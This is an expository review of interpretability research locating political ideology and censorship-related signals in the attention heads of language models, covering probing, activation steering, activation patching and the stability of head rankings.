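For the first task, GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the names of 40 lawmakers. They covered abortion, the border wall, transgender people's use of bathrooms, military aid to Ukraine and Israel, and humanitarian aid to Gaza. Zhang asked each steered model whether a statement leaned liberal or conservative. Llama-2 labelled most statements conservative when 32 of its heads were steered left, and most of them liberal when the heads were steered right. Zhang compares this to confirmation bias, with the model judging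 each statement relative to its own new position.

Zhang converted the labels to numbers, averaged them over the 240 statements at each of seven values of $\alpha$, and correlated the averages with $\alpha$.

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
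| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

According to Zhang, a negative value means steering left produces more conservative labels. This contradicts the paper's coding, which assigns +2 to liberal and −2 to conservative. With that coding, the behaviour described for Llama-2 would give a positive correlation. Zhang may have used the opposite coding in the analysis. Either way, Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 have opposite signs for every number of heads except 32, and the sign also changes within Llama-3.1 and Qwen.

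Each correlation is based on only seven averages and measures how steadily the labels change, not by how much. A regular shift in a few labels could therefore give a value near 1. The weaker values, such as 0.35 for Qwen and −0.55 for Llama-3.1, may mean only that the labels did not change steadily with $\alpha$, so the switches in sign within a model are uncertain. The contrast between −0.98 in Llama-2 and 0.88 in Llama-3.1 with eight heads is harder to dismiss.

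Zhang suggests that Llama-3.1 represents its own ideological position and the bias of a text along the same axis. A simpler possibility is that steering the model in the conservative direction makes it more likely to output the word "conservative", regardless of the statement's content. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found that steering, including steering of selected heads, can favour particular answer symbols over the meanings assigned to them. Zhang could test this by having the model answer A or B and swapping the meanings of the two letters halfway through.

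Llama-2's results could also have an explanation other than confirmation bias. The lawmakers came from across the political spectrum, so a model that gives nearly all their statements the same label may no longer be distinguishing between them. Zhang does not report whether the steered model still labeled Democrats' statements liberal more often than Republicans'. If it did, that would support the idea that the model's viewpoint had shifted.

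The voting task used 40 differently worded prompts that asked the models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, answering as a liberal or a conservative. Zhang limited $\alpha$ to between −20 and 20 because stronger steering often produced incoherent answers. When answering as a liberal, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden regardless of steering. When answering as a conservative, Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered to the right. The 2025 paper describes Llama-3.1 as responding in the expected direction and Qwen as mostly unresponsive, while Zhang's thesis describes a weak, inconsistent shift to the right in both.

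In the paper, Zhang suggested that votes may depend on something other than the liberal–conservative direction, or that training with human feedback makes models resist steering on elections. The thesis adds that the instruction to answer as a liberal or conservative may fix the model's position so firmly that steering has little further effect. This is plausible because "As a liberal, I would vote for" leaves little doubt about the next word. Repeating the test without a stated ideology would show how much the instruction matters.

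A different intervention can change simulated votes substantially. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) added a direction based on voters' race at layer 16 of a Llama model, which raised the predicted Democratic vote share from 58% to 99%. That experiment used descriptions of real survey respondents and changed the residual stream directly, so it does not show which part of Zhang's set-up prevented a similar effect.

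In the third task, Zhang had Llama-2 rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language while steering 32 of its heads, and GPT-5 rated the results. The rewrites moved left at $\alpha = -30$ and right at $\alpha = 30$. For example, a statement about transgender students gained a reference to "systemic oppression" when Zhang steered the model left. The rewrite steered right emphasised privacy and individual actions but became incoherent. Steering also moved essays in the expected direction in the work of Kim and colleagues. Its effect on one-word answers about bias and voting is much less consistent.

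### From text to images

Zhang's thesis extends the work to models that process or create images. Zhang mapped the scores from the lawmaker probes in Qwen3-VL across the members' official portraits. The largest difference between the parties was near the eyes, which is consistent with the model recognising some of the politicians.

Zhang then applied the probes to 25,000 general photographs from the website Unsplash. Images with liberal scores included crowded cities, public transport, environmental protests and Pride symbols. Those with conservative scores included cattle, cowboys, petrol stations and open countryside. The photographs have no political labels, and Zhang presents the patterns as ideas for further research, not as a measure of accuracy. The patterns suggest that the direction reflects cultural associations as well as voting records, but a systematic count would be needed to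 rule out that the examples were chosen selectively.

Zhang tested steering on Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens using the same Llama-based network that processes text, so Zhang could shift the selected heads at each image token as in text. With the prompt "A politician", steering left produced softer expressions, and steering right produced a stiffer posture and a more severe face.

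For the prompt "Hillary Clinton", Zhang used $\alpha = -100$ and $\alpha = 100$. When steered left, the image showed her among crowds in a Zhongshan suit, a style associated with Mao Zedong. When steered right, it showed her in a black leather jacket in a darker scene. The suit suggests that the direction may capture associations with communism as well as American liberalism. But these are single examples at very large values of $\alpha$. They show that steering can change images, but without ratings of many images or a comparison with random directions, they don't show how reliably it changes political content.

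### Labelled statements and five languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, selected heads using political statements instead of lawmakers' names. They trained a classifier for each head of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative statements. The classifier for head 19 in layer 30 was the most accurate, at 90%. Classifiers for heads in layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 also exceeded 80%.

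For steering, they used the difference between a head's average activations for the two groups of statements, the type of direction that had worked best for Li and colleagues. With $\mu^{(1)}$ and $\mu^{(0)}$ for the two averages, the direction and the intervention are

$$v_{\ell,h} = \frac{\mu^{(1)}_{\ell,h}-\mu^{(0)}_{\ell,h}}{\big\lVert \mu^{(1)}_{\ell,h}-\mu^{(0)}_{\ell,h}\big\rVert} \qquad x^{(\alpha)}_{\ell,h} = x_{\ell,h} + \alpha\,\sigma_{\ell,h}\,v_{\ell,h}$$

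The division gives every direction a length of 1, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along that direction. In the main experiment, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 25 and steered 256 heads, a quarter of the model's total.

They measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions on topics such as the economy, religion and sex. Respondents agree or disagree with each one, and their answers determine their position on an economic left–right axis and a social libertarian–authoritarian axis. They introduced the propositions with 11 differently worded prompts. In English, steering moved the model's average position in the intended direction with all 11 prompts.

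Gurgurov and colleagues then applied the directions learned from English statements to Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The answers shifted in these languages too, which suggests that the directions depend on more than English vocabulary. However, the model often refused to answer or answered irrelevantly. The table shows the average number of unusable answers at $\alpha = 25$.

| Language | Without steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
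|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

In Turkish, steering left made more than half of the 62 answers unusable. The model's new position is based on fewer than 30 answers, so part of the apparent shift could come from which propositions it still answered. Comparing only the propositions it answered both before and after steering would avoid this problem. The Slovenian results are more convincing because almost all the answers remained usable.

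Gurgurov and colleagues did not compare the selected heads with random ones. Their best heads are mostly in the late layers where Kim and colleagues found no steering effect in Llama-2. The two results are compatible, because a set of 256 heads almost certainly includes many from earlier layers, and those could account for the whole shift. Steering the selected heads above and below layer 22 separately would show whether late heads contribute when the directions come from political statements and average activations.

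## Heads that respond to politically censored topics in Chinese models

Different measures can rank a model's heads differently. When Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, applied three measures to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the head that came first on one came sixth on another and 149th on the third. The measures concern whether a prompt touches a topic that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, not whether it leans left or right, so the results can't show which heads carry partisan ideology. The same methods could still test the heads that predict lawmakers' scores.

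Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to keep politically sensitive content out of public AI services. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, compared with at most 2.8% for the five others. The difference was much smaller for less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove the rules caused the refusals.

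### Perfect accuracy on shuffled labels

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Frank trained linear probes on the activations of whole layers to distinguish 24 sensitive prompts from 24 controls. The probes reached 100% accuracy on these 48 prompts, but probes trained on shuffled labels also reached 100%, as did a probe that separated prompts about food from prompts about technology. With about 85 weights for each prompt, the probes could fit almost any labels. A probe trained on a single head's 128 activations would still have more weights than prompts, so a head map based on 48 training prompts could show perfect scores for every head.

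A probe trained on shuffled labels would fail on new prompts, because nothing in a new prompt predicts a random label. But if questions about Tiananmen Square appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can still succeed by detecting the word "Tiananmen". Frank therefore left out one topic category at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the missing one. To identify Tiananmen questions after training only on topics such as Tibet and Hong Kong, the probe has to use something these topics share. The probes for sensitive topics kept an accuracy of 91% to 100%, while the control probes fell to chance.

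Each held-out category had only two to eight prompts, so one mistake changes its score by at least 12.5 percentage points. A probe could also pass by detecting questions about China rather than censored topics, because in Frank's prompt pairs the sensitive question is about China and the control is about another country, as in "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" and "Is Vladimir Putin a dictator?". A 17-prompt test counts against this, because the same keyword received different scores in different contexts and scored weakly in a question about tourism. Adding many controls about uncensored Chinese topics would test this possibility properly.

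Models in which probes could detect sensitive topics gave very different answers about them. Frank asked four of these models 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 78%. GLM-4-9B, also from a Chinese company, was accurate in 88%, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini evaded the question in 59%. A fifth model, Yi-1.5-9B, refused none of the questions in English and only 6.2% in Chinese, although probes could detect the sensitive topics in that model too.

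### Three rankings of the same heads

Frank looked for heads that affect the answer by comparing pairs of similar prompts, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?". Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in total. Frank numbers layers and heads from 0 and writes L17.H17 for layer 17, head 17.

Output attribution measures how much a head directly favours a refusal over an answer. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the token's own vector with the final residual stream. The stream is a sum of contributions, so each head's share of the score can be calculated separately. Leaving out the final normalisation, it is

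$$A_h = (u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{answer}})^\top Q_h x_h$$

Here $u_{\text{refuse}}$ is the average vector for tokens such as "Sorry" and "cannot", and $u_{\text{answer}}$ is the vector for the token that begins the model's answer to the control question. Frank ranked the heads by how much $A_h$ differs on average between the sensitive and control prompts. Heads in layers 28 to 35 dominate this ranking.

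Directional intervention changes part of a head's activation. If $q_h$ is a direction of length 1 for political sensitivity in that head, the new activation is

$$x'_h = x_h - 5\,(x_h \cdot q_h)\,q_h$$

A factor of 1 would remove the component along $q_h$. A factor of 5 turns a component of 0.2 into −0.8, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as large. Frank then measured how much the intervention raises the model's probability of responding to the sensitive prompt with the text it wrote for the control prompt. L22.H7 has the largest effect. On 120 pairs, changing it makes each token of the control text about 15% more likely on average. Of the top 20 heads, 13 are in layers 22 and 23.

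Activation swapping replaces a head's whole activation with the one it produces for the other prompt in the pair. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average negative log-probability per token of the control text after prompt $p$, so that a higher value means less likely text. With $s$ for the sensitive prompt and $c$ for the control, the two scores are

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s)-\ell(s;\,h\leftarrow c)}{\ell(s)-\ell(c)} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\,h\leftarrow s)-\ell(c)}{\ell(s)-\ell(c)}$$

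where the numerators and denominators are averages over all pairs. Necessity is the share of the gap between the prompts that closes when the head receives its control activation. Sufficiency is the share that opens when the head receives its sensitive activation during the control prompt.

L17.H17 has the strongest combination of necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%). If $\ell$ were 2 after the sensitive prompt and 1 after the control, the necessity swap would lower the 2 to 1.9887, and the sufficiency swap would raise the 1 to 1.0034. Both effects are small, and over 98% of the gap remains after the necessity swap.

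| Measure | Top head | Rank of L17.H17 |
|---|---|---|
| Output attribution | L35.H25 | 149th of 1,152 |
| Directional intervention | L22.H7 | 6th |
| Activation swapping | L17.H17 | 1st of 10 tested |

Frank swapped only the top ten heads from the directional intervention, so a head outside that list could have a larger swapping effect than L17.H17. L17.H17's effect is small but consistent across prompts. To check that the result was not chance, Frank randomly reversed the signs of the effects for each prompt pair 10,000 times. No trial produced a combined score as high as the real one, even when Frank took the best of the ten heads each time.

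The head maps for lawmakers show the accuracy of probes trained on single heads. None of the three measures gives that accuracy, so we don't know where L17.H17 would rank on such a map.

### Why the rankings disagree

Output attribution measures only a head's direct contribution to the final scores. Suppose L17.H17 adds information about a sensitive topic to the residual stream, and L22.H7 uses it to push the output towards refusal. Almost none of that push is then attributed to L17.H17, although it depends on both heads. Swapping L17.H17's activation also changes the input to L22.H7, so the resulting change in the output includes L17.H17's indirect effect.

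Frank tested this explanation by setting L17.H17's output to zero and recalculating the direct contributions of six later heads. Five became 5% to 26% weaker, while L22.H6 changed in the opposite direction. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, removing L17.H17 weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing each of ten random heads from similar layers weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. This is good evidence that L17.H17 influences the later heads more than most of its neighbours do, but the tests measured contributions inside the model, not changes in the text it writes.

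A head's rank also depends on the direction used for attribution. When Frank measured contributions along a probe's direction for sensitive topics, counting only heads up to layer 17, L17.H17 ranked second. It contributes strongly to the sensitivity signal at layer 17 but very little to the choice of the first word.

A head can also be necessary for an output but not sufficient, or the reverse, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with two simple circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If an output needs both head A and head B, disrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either head is enough, restoring one recovers the output, but disrupting one has no effect. A head that fails one of these tests may still matter. Frank treats heads that pass both tests as possible triggers and those that pass only the necessity test as amplifiers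 of a signal from elsewhere.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), a study of pattern tasks, similarly separates the questions of whether a head's output represents the pattern, whether restoring the head should improve the answer, and whether removing a growing set of such heads changes behaviour.

### What the swapped activations contain

Swapping a head's activations between two prompts is more specific than setting the head to zero, because it leaves alone everything the prompts have in common. The components it finds therefore depend on which prompts the researcher chooses to contrast. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that deal with political leaders in general.

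The choice of control text makes L17.H17 hard to interpret. In the Tiananmen pair, the control text is the model's answer about the Berlin Wall, which would be unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square even in a model without censorship. A head that only carried the subject of the question could therefore score above zero on both necessity and sufficiency. Outright refusal cannot explain the gap for most pairs, because an automated count found only 9 refusals among Qwen3-8B's answers to the 120 sensitive prompts, and two human raters counted 22 and 44.

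Some evidence suggests that L17.H17 does more than carry the subject of the question. Frank reports that it attends mainly to the relevant word in sensitive prompts but to punctuation in control prompts. A direct test would swap activations between two uncensored topics, such as the Berlin Wall and the Watergate scandal. If L17.H17 had the strongest effect in this swap too, it would probably be carrying the subject and not its sensitivity.

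### How stable the top ten are

Published head rankings rarely include a measure of their uncertainty, an omission that *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out in this kind of research generally. Frank did measure it, by drawing 24 prompt pairs at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, and ranking the heads again. Frank repeated this 2,000 times and compared each new top ten with the original using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

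The average overlap was 0.66 for output attribution and 0.92 for directional intervention. Two lists of ten that share eight heads have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, and lists that share nine have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. So about eight of the ten heads typically stayed the same for attribution, and nine or ten did for directional intervention. This calculation would be meaningless for swapping, because its top ten is drawn from only ten heads and cannot change.

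Resampling reuses the same prompts, so it can't show what happens with different wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that rephrasing prompts also changes which components seem important, because different templates tend to activate different parts of the model. Frank did repeat the analysis on sets of 32 and 120 pairs. The three strongest heads in layers 22 and 23 stayed the same, but about half of those ranked 7th to 20th changed. In Llama-3.2-3B, the head that Frank selected by swapping was L13.H18 with 16 pairs and L27.H1 with 120.

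Rankings can also change with the exact definition of a measure. When output attribution was defined with "The" as the start of every answer, the overall order of heads had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the other definitions, but only two of the top five heads stayed the same. There could be similar changes at the top despite the correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 that Nourji found between head maps for different Congresses. In a test on Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* compared full swapping, using average activations, with a faster approximation. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, even though the correlation across all heads was only 0.60.

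### Smaller and larger models

In two smaller models, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, directional intervention and swapping rank the same head first. This head is L13.H7 in Phi-4-mini, with a necessity of 3.4%, and L13.H2 in Gemma-2-2B, with 8.4%. However, Frank seems to have tested these models on harmful requests paired with harmless ones, not on political questions. If so, the results concern refusal in general.

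Removing the top head weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma test also included two heads from layers 8 and 12, which a change in layer 13 cannot affect. Their measured contributions still changed by up to 0.001, because the final normalisation rescales every contribution when the residual stream changes. The two later heads that weakened changed by 0.005 and 0.010, so normalisation alone probably does not explain the result.

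Frank applied directional intervention and swapping to nine more models. The same head ranked first under both methods in only four of the twelve models. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same families. The intervention effect is the fall in $\ell$ for the control text, in nats per token.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Largest intervention effect | Necessity of the head chosen by swapping |
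|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 → 9 | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8 → 14 | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 → 72 | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 32 | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% |

The intervention effect is weaker in every larger model, especially in Qwen2.5, while necessity rises in Qwen3. Frank suggests that larger models spread the computation over more heads. Backup heads could also hide part of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how other heads sometimes compensate when one is disrupted, and cite a study in which they replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. With similar compensation here, a head's normal contribution could be roughly three times as large as a single-head test indicates.

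Testing groups of heads reduces this problem. When Frank swapped ten heads from five layers together, their necessity was 3.3 times that of the top head alone. Feed-forward networks in Qwen3-8B also supply about 23% of the direct contribution to the output on the 120 varied pairs and about 61% on prompts about a single topic.

The choice of candidate heads can affect the result even when the swapping method stays the same. In Llama-3.3-70B, Frank used output attribution to find L77.H47, which had a necessity of 1.3%. Another screening method found L26.H40, 51 layers earlier, with a necessity of 2.0%. But L26.H40's sufficiency was slightly negative, so it does not meet Frank's definition of a trigger.

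## Why some heads and layers might carry political information

Where probes find political information depends on the model and on what the prompt contains.

| Input | Model | Highest probe scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker's name | Llama-2 | Heads in layers 14 to 18 |
| Lawmaker's name | Vicuna | Heads in layers 14 to 29 |
| Lawmaker's tweet | Llama-3.1 | Whole layers from 14 onwards |
| Liberal or conservative statement | Llama-3.1 | Heads in layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 |

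The words of a tweet or statement contain political evidence. When given only a name, which contains little beyond hints about gender or ethnicity, the model has to get any other political information from its weights. Research on how models recall facts offers an explanation for the results on names, but the results on text need a different one.

### Retrieving facts about a named person

Take the prompt "In 2019, Tim Scott said that". Tim Scott is a Republican senator from South Carolina, but the same Congress included David Scott, a Democratic representative from Georgia, so the surname alone does not settle the party. If the model retrieves facts about the person, it would go through roughly these steps:

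1. At the token "Scott", heads in the early layers copy in "Tim", so that the vector there represents the full name.
2. Feed-forward networks at the same token add facts associated with the name, such as "senator", "South Carolina" and "Republican".
3. At the last token, "that", heads collect information from the other words, which indicate that a politician is about to make a statement.
4. Heads in the middle layers at "that" put a high weight on "Scott" and copy some of the facts. A probe on one of these heads can then predict the voting record.

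These steps are based on work by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 prompts for each. The model completed each prompt with the correct fact, such as "Apple" for "Beats Music is owned by".

Researchers examined what the vector at the last token of a name contains by listing its 50 highest-scoring tokens and counting how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose with depth to almost half. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football" and "NFL". In GPT-2, switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward networks at the name's last token cut the share by about 88%, while switching off the attention heads there cut it by less than 30%.

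To test the later steps, Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the name across several neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. This effect came in earlier layers, which fits the order of steps 3 and 4. The attention heads also copy selectively. When a layer's heads ranked the right answer first, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name.

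*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites, early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the last token, in all the newer language models it tested. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used these sites when an image of the subject replaced the name. This could explain why Zhang's probes, trained on lawmakers' names, partly worked on their portraits. However, step 2 may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall in Qwen-based models depends mainly on early attention layers, not feed-forward networks. One of Nourji's three models was Qwen-2.5-7B.

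Fact retrieval would explain why the best heads for names are rarely in early layers. It also fits the weak results for the European Parliament, whose members probably appear less often in English text. However, Geva and colleagues used prompts that ask for a particular fact, whereas the lawmaker prompt does not ask for party and the name-reversal prompt is unrelated to politics. For fact retrieval to explain these results, some heads would have to copy facts about a person that the task does not need.

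Some heads involved in recall would not stand out on a head map. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that attend mainly to the words for the requested relation and hardly respond to the subject. In the lawmaker prompt, such a head might respond to "a politician in the United States" and make political words more likely whoever the speaker is. Its output would be nearly the same for all 552 names, so a probe could not use it to rank them, and the head would score low even if it helps the model write about politics.

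### Tracing a prediction back to the name

Attention patterns offer a way to test this explanation. A head's activation is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the probe's prediction splits into one part for each token:

$$\theta^\top x = \sum_j a_j\,\theta^\top v_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value vector. Suppose a head at "that" puts a weight of 0.7 on "Scott" and 0.3 on "said", and the probe's coefficients give their value vectors scores of 0.8 and −0.1. The prediction is 0.56 − 0.03 = 0.53, and almost all of it comes from the name. The attention weights alone would not be enough to make this prediction, because a head can put a high weight on a token whose value vector contains nothing political.

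If a head retrieves facts from the name, most of the variation in its predictions across lawmakers should come from the last token of the name. If the variation comes from "said" or "that" instead, an earlier head has already moved the information there, and the high-scoring head is only passing it on.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) used a similar breakdown for probes that identify the relation between two things, such as a bridge that crosses a river. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the heads' full contributions picked the correct relation from five options 91.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 64.6% when the probes used only the part that came from the last token of the first thing's name. This shows that a large part of a head's information can come from tokens other than the name. The result does not contradict fact retrieval, because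 a relation depends on the other words in a sentence more than a person's party does.

A useful test would compare the layer at which political information first appears at each token. If the model assembles the facts at the name first, a probe at "Scott" should predict party several layers before a probe at "that" can. If both first succeed at the same layer, or the probe at "that" succeeds first, step 2 is probably wrong. Blocking attention to the name in every layer would not be a useful test, because the lawmaker prompts differ only in the name and the probes would fail whichever explanation was right.

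### A general representation of viewpoint

A model could also represent political viewpoint because doing so helps it predict text. Suppose, with made-up rates, that Democrats write "undocumented immigrants" 70% of the time and "illegal immigrants" the other 30%, while Republicans write "undocumented" 20% of the time. If authors are equally likely to be from either party, the model's best prediction for "undocumented" without information about the author's party is 45%, and its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual word) is 0.69. With that information, the average loss is 0.56. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, and a single left–right direction could improve predictions of many such words.

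Such a direction would not depend on knowing who is speaking. This fits Tam's results on tweets and the essays that Kim and colleagues coloured token by token, where the prompt named no speaker. The lawmaker probes also worked on news outlets, but this is weaker support because the model could recall facts about an outlet as it does about a senator.

The name-reversal control suggests that viewpoint is not the only explanation, since the model had no statement to write. The head maps also seem to differ between names and text. Gurgurov and colleagues regard their map for political statements as consistent with the lawmaker study, but their best head is much later in the model than most of Llama-2's best heads for names. Nourji mapped Llama-3.1 with lawmakers' names, so names and statements could be compared within one model. If both depend on the same viewpoint direction, probes trained on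 names should also classify the statements without retraining.

A prompt in which the speaker's record conflicts with the statement would separate the two explanations more clearly. An example is "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren surprised her colleagues by supporting a ban on abortion. She said that". Because Warren is a liberal senator, a head that retrieves facts about her should still give a liberal score, while a head that tracks the viewpoint of the coming text should give a more conservative one. A second version in which she opposes the ban would use nearly the same vocabulary.

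Some heads might respond to the speaker's name and others to the text of the statement. The model could first use facts about the speaker to estimate their viewpoint, then update that estimate as the statement continues. If so, the heads that respond to the name should mostly be in earlier layers than those that respond to the text.

### Many heads with the same information

Once a few heads have copied information about a lawmaker's party to the last token, the residual stream carries it into later layers. Any later head that puts a high weight on that token may pass the information along, even if the head's usual function is unrelated to politics. We would therefore expect many heads to score well and the best to score only slightly higher than the next best, as the maps show.

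The averages Kim and colleagues calculated give a rough idea of how much the heads overlap. Llama-2's 32 best heads each have a correlation of about 0.84 with the lawmakers' scores. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation and scale the predictions and the true scores to a variance of 1, each head's prediction is 0.84 times the true score plus an error with a variance of $1 - 0.84^2 = 0.29$. If the errors were independent, averaging 32 heads would reduce this variance to 0.009 and raise the correlation to 0.99.

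The actual average reached only 0.870, as we would expect if about three quarters of the error variance were common to all 32 heads. The heads therefore make mostly the same mistakes, so adding more of them provides little new information. Some of these mistakes may have other causes, though. Ocasio-Cortez's misleading score would add to every probe's measured error, and probes that mainly detect party would all have trouble ordering members within a party.

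Legal concepts in Gemma-2-27B show a similar pattern. Probes were used to detect five legal principles, such as free expression and due process, in the model's activations for the facts of 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases. Attention heads contributed much of the signal, which was spread across many heads rather than concentrated in a few. Most of these heads' attention went to words other than obvious keywords such as "speech" or "press". The evidence is limited because there were only 49 cases and thousands of activations per layer, and it concerns legal principles rather than political party.

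Other abilities do depend on specialised heads. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long document and looked for heads that copied it into the answer. Only about 3% to 6% of heads did so in at least a tenth of cases. Removing the 50 heads that copied it most often brought every model's score on the task below 50%, while removing random heads had much less effect. The heads were partly redundant, because weaker ones still retrieved part of the sentence when only the strongest were removed. These heads copy text from the prompt, so they may not be the ones that retrieve a lawmaker's party.

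To test for redundancy, a researcher could remove Llama-2's head 18 in layer 15 and train new probes on the heads in later layers. If the probes' scores barely change, other heads supply the same information. If the scores fall much further than after removing a random head from layer 15, head 18 is an important source. Frank's removal test suggests that the censorship head is an important source for sensitive topics, although the test measured later heads' contributions to the output, not probe scores.

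### Why late layers can be readable but hard to steer

Information persists in the residual stream, so a probe can still find political party in the last layers even if the model no longer uses it. Steering works only if the rest of the model responds to the change.

Suppose the stream at the last token, after the final layer, has just two numbers, 0.8 for party and 1.0 for the choice of the next word. If the scoring vectors are (0, 2) for "we" and (0, 1) for "they", the words score 2 and 1. Adding 5 to the party number leaves both scores unchanged, although a probe would detect a large shift to the right. The same change in an earlier layer could affect the text, because a later head or feed-forward network might use the party number to choose the words.

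Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small steering push into three factors. Let $s$ be the change in each word's score, and let $r$ be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The total probability of the concept's words then changes by approximately

$$\Delta P \approx \sigma_p(s)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, s)$$

The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push affects the output, and is zero in the two-number example. The second, responsiveness, measures how easily the concept's words can gain probability in this context. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's words over others.

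Because $r$ is either 0 or 1, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the current probability of the concept's words. Responsiveness is 0.5 if $q$ is 50% and 0.1 if $q$ is 1%, so the same push has a fifth of the effect. This might help explain why steering works better on immigration than on free speech. But $q$ does not depend on which layer the researcher steers, so the difference between early and late layers must come from capacity or alignment.

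Late layers do not seem to lack usable directions in general. In the four models that Shafran and Geva studied, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions in a typical layer, around 1% of the total, but this number increased with depth. The probe may instead learn the wrong direction, because several directions can predict party about equally well and its training does not favour those that affect the output. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to sensitive directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy in detecting concepts fell by only 3%.

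Late steering can work when the answer is a single word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* changed answers from "London" to "Paris" by steering Gemma-2-2B at a late layer, but had no success at the middle layer. By the late layers, the direction for a city corresponds almost directly to the city's name. Political slant develops over many words, and often no single next word expresses it. If this is why late steering failed on essays, steering the same late heads should still affect whether the model answers "Democrat" or "Republican" when asked for a senator's party. If neither the essays nor the party answers change, the model probably makes little use of the information in those heads.

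A direction can also overlap with information the model needs for other purposes. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that 88% of the signal used for steering was shared with computation relevant to the task. Removing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question.

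Self-repair, in which later layers undo a steering change as in *Stories in Space*, is a less likely reason that steering the late layers failed. An early change passes through more layers, so self-repair would affect it more, yet Kim and colleagues found that steering the earlier layers worked better.

### Why head numbers can match after fine-tuning

A head's number is only a label, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads and the order of a sum does not matter. Swapping heads 3 and 18 in a layer of Llama-2, along with all their matrices, would not change the text the model produces.

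Training starts from random weights, so chance helps determine which head takes on which function. The head that copies facts about people may therefore have a different number in each separately trained model. This is consistent with Mistral and Llama-2 sharing none of their ten best heads. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from a trained model and usually changes its weights only slightly, so a head can keep its function.

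Vicuna and Llama-2 share four of their top ten heads, which fits this explanation. The chance that two random sets of ten heads share at least four is about one in a million, but this overstates how surprising the matches are, because high-scoring heads cluster in certain layers. Comparing head numbers within each layer accounts for this clustering. Both top tens include heads in layers 14, 16, 17, 18 and 26, and they share a head in each of these layers except 18. If the head numbers within these layers were random, we would expect about 0.2 matches in total instead of four.

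Wu and colleagues found the same pattern for heads that copy text from long documents. The heads' scores had a correlation above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, including chat models and models adapted to longer documents. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1.

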